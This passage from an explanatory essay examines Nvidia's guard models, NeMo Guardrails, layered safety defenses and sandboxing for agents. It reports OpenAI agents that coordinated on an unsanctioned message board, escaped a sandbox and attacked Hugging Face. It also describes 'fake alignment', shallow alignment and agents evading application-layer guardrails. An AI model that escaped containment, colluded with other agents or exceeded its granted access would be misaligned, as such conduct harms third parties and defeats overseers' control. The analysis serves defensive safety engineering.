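Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, which Nvidia released in November 2025, combines the work of the three papers in one product. According to Nvidia, it is a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on *CantTalkAboutThis* and a safety dataset with the Aegis 2.0 categories. The explanations used in training are one sentence long. Developers supply their own policy in plain language and can turn the reasoning on or off in the NeMo Guardrails configuration. *Custom Policy Enforcement with Reasoning*, the post that presented the model, lists Rebedea first among its five authors and argues that fixed classifiers are poorly suited to the specific rules of fields such as telecommunications and healthcare.

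Its successor, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, came out in June 2026. It is the same size, accepts images and covers 12 languages. The accompanying paper, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026), has five authors, and Rebedea is not one of them.

Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports scores on the same two custom-policy test sets as in 2025, but reasoning no longer gives an advantage on average. The model averages 0.88 without reasoning and 0.87 with it over the four DynaGuardrail categories, and 0.82 and 0.83 over the five CoSA settings. Scores for individual policies change more. Reasoning raises the score by 0.11 for game development and lowers it by 0.13 for film production. The average advantage may have disappeared because training on reasoned examples also improves the model's performance without reasoning, as it did in 2025 for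 the guard trained both ways.

Singh and colleagues recommend using reasoning selectively, for audits and policy review. That is reasonable for speed, but if Na is right, the explanation an auditor reads justifies the model's verdict and may not show what produced it.

Nvidia also ran the new guard on ordinary questions about images, all presumed harmless. It flagged 0.1% of questions about diagrams, 3% of college-level exam questions and 6% of questions about documents. The 6% rate could be a problem for a bank whose customers upload statements and letters.

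Nvidia's guards rank in the upper middle of the field in other groups' tests. In *TRACE*, an 8B Nemotron guard came eighth of 18 on prompts, with an F1 score of 86.0%, and ninth on final responses, with 80.8%. It ranked higher, fifth with 77.7%, on the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which is harder for most guards to judge. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the 4B reasoning guard on text and measured 80.0% on prompts and 71.1% on responses, compared with 84.3% and 78.8% for the best versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Zhu and colleagues make a competing guard, and neither comparison includes custom policies, the main selling point of the Nvidia models.

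Calvi and colleagues tested guard models, including Nemotron 3.5, on unseen policies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard came first with an F1 score of 94.1%, ahead of Nemotron 3.5 and the team's own Shieldstral, which answers with a single word and scored 91.3%. The team built the test by the same method as part of Shieldstral's training data, which may have given Shieldstral an advantage. GPT-OSS-Safeguard reasons before it answers, but it also has 20 billion parameters, five times as many as Nemotron 3.5, so the results don't show whether reasoning explains its lead.

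## Rebedea's views on practical safety and the objections to them

A bank that has chosen its rails and guard models still has to decide how far to rely on them. Two of Rebedea's joint works address that question: the 2023 toolkit paper, which has five authors, and a tutorial presented with nine others at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The 2023 paper doesn't discuss catastrophic risk, AI regulation or a pause in development, but since its subject is a software toolkit, the omission isn't evidence of Rebedea's opinion on any of them.

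### Advice for companies that use rails

Rebedea and colleagues concede that programmable rails are "not a perfect solution". They advise developers to combine the toolkit with the model's embedded rails where possible, especially for safety. They make an exception for rails that keep an assistant on its task, because nobody can train a custom model for every task and topic. By this reasoning, the bank could rely on a Colang flow alone to keep its assistant off politics, but not to stop it from helping a fraudster.

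The exception makes sense when mistakes do little harm, as when the bank's chatbot comments on a party's tax plan and embarrasses the bank. But an assistant that drifts into medical or investment advice has also left its topic, and somebody may get hurt. The bank would do better to consider how bad a failure could be than whether the rail counts as topical.

Rebedea and colleagues also tell developers to test their rails thoroughly before putting an application into production. They supply evaluation tools and describe the toolkit's sample applications as demonstrations that developers should customize and strengthen. They don't specify how much testing is enough. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a rail handles *n* independent test messages without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A hundred tests without a failure therefore can't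 rule out a failure rate of 3%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the bank would need about 3,000 such tests, and it would have to repeat them after changing its LLM. Even then, the result would apply only to messages like those tested, and attackers look for messages that the testers didn't think of.

Rebedea and colleagues let the deployer decide what counts as harmful. They consider the evaluation of output moderation subjective because organizations disagree about what to let through. A deployer can easily reword the moderation prompts to reflect its own beliefs.

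*LLM Safety Overview*, a set of slides from the 2025 tutorial, illustrates how far such beliefs can differ. One sample policy, from a game studio, permits slurs and graphic fights. Another, from a children's publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, bans references to alcohol and allows only male-female couples. A disclaimer states that the policies don't represent the presenters' views, but the slides call for guards that follow the deployer's policy when a user's request conflicts with it.

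The customers and readers affected by such a policy have no say in it, and a careless deployer can set the standard too low. Embedded rails provide some protection. If the bank rents its model from a lab, the model will refuse certain requests even if the bank's own rails allow them. But a deployer that can retrain the model can remove that protection.

### Which risks to put on the list

The slides also give three principles for designing a safety taxonomy, citing an outside paper. The slides are shared, so the advice is the group's and not Rebedea's alone. The principles are that a taxonomy should prioritize concrete, present-day harms, separate two risks only if they need different remedies, and, where possible, tie its categories to legal standards such as the EU's AI legislation or its privacy law, the GDPR.

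The principles respond to a practical problem with the lists of harms that guard models use. The lists differ, none has become standard, and one of the most comprehensive, the AIR taxonomy of 2024, contains 314 risks. A bank can't write and test a separate response for each of them. It could put questions about politics and rival banks into one category, because its assistant declines both in the same way. A customer who mentions suicide needs a very different reply from one who is planning a fraud, so their messages belong in separate categories.

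This rule is good for people who run a system, but it can mislead those who train a guard. In the Aegis 2.0 work, finer categories made the guard better even at telling safe from unsafe, where the remedy is the same for every category. Ghosh, Rebedea, Sreedhar and Parisien worked on that dataset and also presented the tutorial.

Tying categories to law makes them easier to defend, since the bank can show a regulator where each one came from. It helps less with the bank's own rules, because the bank also wants to ban topics that are legal to discuss in most countries, such as an election. Laws also differ between countries and are usually passed after the harm they address has occurred.

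### The case for layers

The slides list four stages at which someone can make an LLM safer: the choice of training data, alignment training, prompting, and external checks such as guard models. The earlier stages have more influence on the model, but the later ones are easier and cheaper. Nvidia recommends a similar combination of safety training during development and NeMo Guardrails once the model is running.

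The argument for combining training with an outside check is that training leaves gaps, an outside check catches some of the resulting failures, and the two fail on different inputs.

Training can leave gaps because a model may learn what harmful requests usually look like without learning to recognize what the person wants. The slides call this shallow alignment. They also describe "fake alignment", where a model refuses a harmful request in conversation but does not apply its safety training when the question is multiple-choice. These problems appear under the heading "A case for system-level defenses?"

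Research from Anthropic in 2026 gives some support to both sides. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models then misbehaved almost never on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but didn't help on separate audits. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. These findings are compatible because some training carries over to new situations, but Anthropic can't yet rely on it to do so.

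The premise still holds as long as training leaves some gaps. But as training improves, a guard has fewer harmful replies to catch, while it still blocks harmless messages at the same rate. Eventually, it may catch too few harmful replies to justify its false alarms. This is less likely for a guard that enforces the bank's own rules, because no lab will train a model to follow them.

There is good evidence that an outside check catches some failures. In the 2023 test, gpt-3.5-turbo alone would have answered seven of every 100 harmful prompts, and the rails stopped about six of those seven. The main objection is that each layer also wrongly rejects some harmless messages, and these mistakes mostly add up. If the model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless messages and the outside check wrongly blocks another 3%, about 5% go unanswered.

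Blocking can also be the wrong response to a message that really is about something harmful. The slides recommend deflecting or reframing many unsafe requests rather than flatly refusing, and a guard that only produces a label can't do that. Suppose a customer tells the bank's assistant that debt has made them suicidal. A guard may correctly label the message as suicide and self-harm, but the customer then gets a standard notice, when a well-trained model could have responded with sympathy and a helpline number. The bank can avoid this by using the guard's label to choose a suitable reply, which a programmable rail does well.

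The premise that the two layers fail on different inputs is the weakest. The share of harmful requests that gets past both is:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(guard fails, given that the model has failed)

Suppose the model answers 5% of harmful requests and the guard misses 10% of them. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of harmful requests get past both. If the guard misses half of the requests that fool the model, the figure is 2.5%. If it misses all of them, the figure is 5%, and the guard adds delay and false alarms without preventing any harmful answers.

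Full independence is unlikely, because most guard models are themselves LLMs and were trained on much the same text as the models they check. The Aegis 2.0 guard is a version of Llama 3.1, so a bank that uses it with a Llama-based assistant has two closely related models. With the prompt-based rails of 2023, the same LLM could serve as both assistant and guard. Attackers can also evade guard models, and an attacker who knows about both layers will look for inputs that defeat both.

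Still, there are reasons to expect some difference. A guard has a narrower task than an assistant, which has to be helpful as well as safe. If the guard also checks the reply, it may detect a harmful answer to a question that looked innocent. The bank can measure the difference by running the guard on harmful requests that its own model has answered. Published benchmark scores don't measure it, because the test sets also include many requests that the bank's model would have refused without a guard.

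### When the model can act

An agent can run programs, open files and send requests over a network. A check on text doesn't by itself limit what those programs can access. If the bank's agent writes a script that looks like routine data cleaning, a guard may approve it. The script can still read the payroll files if the agent's account has permission.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. An August 2026 investigation by the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wheatley (2026), in *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents*, dates the incident to May and June and reports that the agents worked together to escape a sandbox, a closed environment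 meant to contain them.

On September 28, 2026, Nvidia launched the Open Agent Safety Platform in response to this and similar incidents. Four Nvidia employees, not including Rebedea, present it in *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (2026). They argue that agents need security controls independent of the agent, and compare the situation with the early web, which became safer when browsers stopped trusting the code in web pages and isolated each page from the rest of the computer.

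The platform's software half, OpenShell, puts each agent in a sandbox that controls which files and networks it can use. According to Nvidia's *OpenShell* page, the software denies access by default and grants only the permissions a task needs. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks outgoing requests and can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. The bank's agent could then look up a balance but not change it. The supervisor also holds the real passwords and keys, and uses them only after a request has passed its checks. Another component uses formal logic either to prove that a set of permissions stays within the operator's limits or to find a specific action that would exceed them.

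The other half, Sentry, runs on a separate chip, BlueField-4. In Nvidia's own server systems, this chip sits on the only path between the agent's machine and the model. Sentry can cut off an agent that tries to escape its container, according to Reuters' *Nvidia releases AI safety software it says could have stopped Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Nvidia's definition of the new platform includes OpenShell, Sentry and the BlueField-4 hardware, but not NeMo Guardrails, which the company offers separately, also for use with agents. Nvidia's case for the platform is an argument against relying on NeMo Guardrails alone. Wheatley reports that Nvidia believes the recent incidents show that agents can too easily get around guardrails at the application layer, where NeMo Guardrails works. Nvidia also calls the built-in guardrails of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor valuable, but points out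 that they are inside the agent. The 2023 paper's warning against using rails on their own has become more important now that models can act.

A sandbox also helps with the weakest premise in the case for layers, because it doesn't interpret language. Wording that gets past both the model and the guard has no effect on a rule that blocks a network address. But for the same reason, a sandbox can't check the content of a permitted action. If the agent may write to customers, the sandbox will let it send a letter with an invented interest rate, and the bank needs a rail to catch that. Sandboxes can also fail through software flaws or because somebody grants an agent more access than it needs.

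Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told reporters that the platform "could have stopped the breach" if leading AI labs had adopted it early for testing their models. This is plausible, because a monitor on separate hardware might have noticed agents escaping their sandbox. But Boitano qualified the statement with "from what we know", and Nvidia has a commercial interest in it, since the company sells the chips involved and, according to Reuters, paid $13 billion for Hugging Face after the attack. Running a similar evaluation inside the platform would provide much better evidence.

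The Straits Times' *Nvidia unveils safety product after rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that more than 100 organizations were working with Nvidia's platform at launch, and that Anthropic had connected its Claude agents to it. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, was not on the list of supporters, as Kobie (2026) notes in *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*. By December 1, Nvidia also counted IBM, Palantir and CrowdStrike as adopters of OpenShell.

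Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, goes further than Boitano. "I believe it's an engineering problem," Huang told CNBC about the runaway agents, adding that if it isn't one, "it's not solvable". But even if engineers can't fully solve the problem, companies or governments can reduce the risk by limiting where agents run and what they control. Huang has also rejected calls for broad AI safety regulation, Reuters reports.

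These are Huang's opinions, and neither appears in the 2023 paper. The tutorial's advice to tie risk categories to law is about how to use existing laws, not whether governments should pass more.

### Present harms and graver ones

The break-in also raises a difficulty for the tutorial's first principle, which gives priority to present-day harms. When Rebedea and the other presenters gave the tutorial in July 2025, probably few companies would have listed hundreds of agents attacking another firm among such harms, yet a year later it had happened. Critics of a focus on present harms can argue that it neglects rarer and graver ones until it is too late to prepare.

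The usual ways of grading guards make this worse. An F1 score gives a missed insult the same weight as missed help with a weapon. A harm that is 10,000 times rarer than another but a million times worse accounts for 100 times as much expected damage. Yet a test set drawn from ordinary conversations may contain no examples of it, so a guard that misses it every time could still get an excellent score.

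The reply is that developers can only defend against harms that people can define and test. Without examples, a developer can't measure how often a guard misses harmful messages. Annotators agreed only about 74% of the time on the relatively familiar harms in Aegis 2.0, and they would probably agree less often on a category such as "could contribute to a catastrophe". A guard trained on those labels would block many harmless messages and offer little protection.

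The principle is also narrower than the objection implies, because it applies only to the list that a working system enforces, not to what researchers study. According to the tutorial abstract by Rebedea and colleagues, one presenter, Liwei Jiang, studies long-term risks such as overreliance on AI and the erosion of human creativity.

The reply works well for guard models, but it is less convincing as a guide to safety in general. Labs can often test for a serious harm by looking for a smaller step that would come before it. For example, they can observe an agent leaving its test environment even if it causes no damage.

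A sandbox that denies access by default doesn't need a list of harms. The bank writes down what the agent may reach, and the sandbox blocks everything else, including routes of attack nobody has thought of. The bank can't list every acceptable sentence, but it can list acceptable subjects. If its topical rule allows only accounts, cards and loans, the assistant should turn away a question about an election even if nobody at the bank thought to ban politics.
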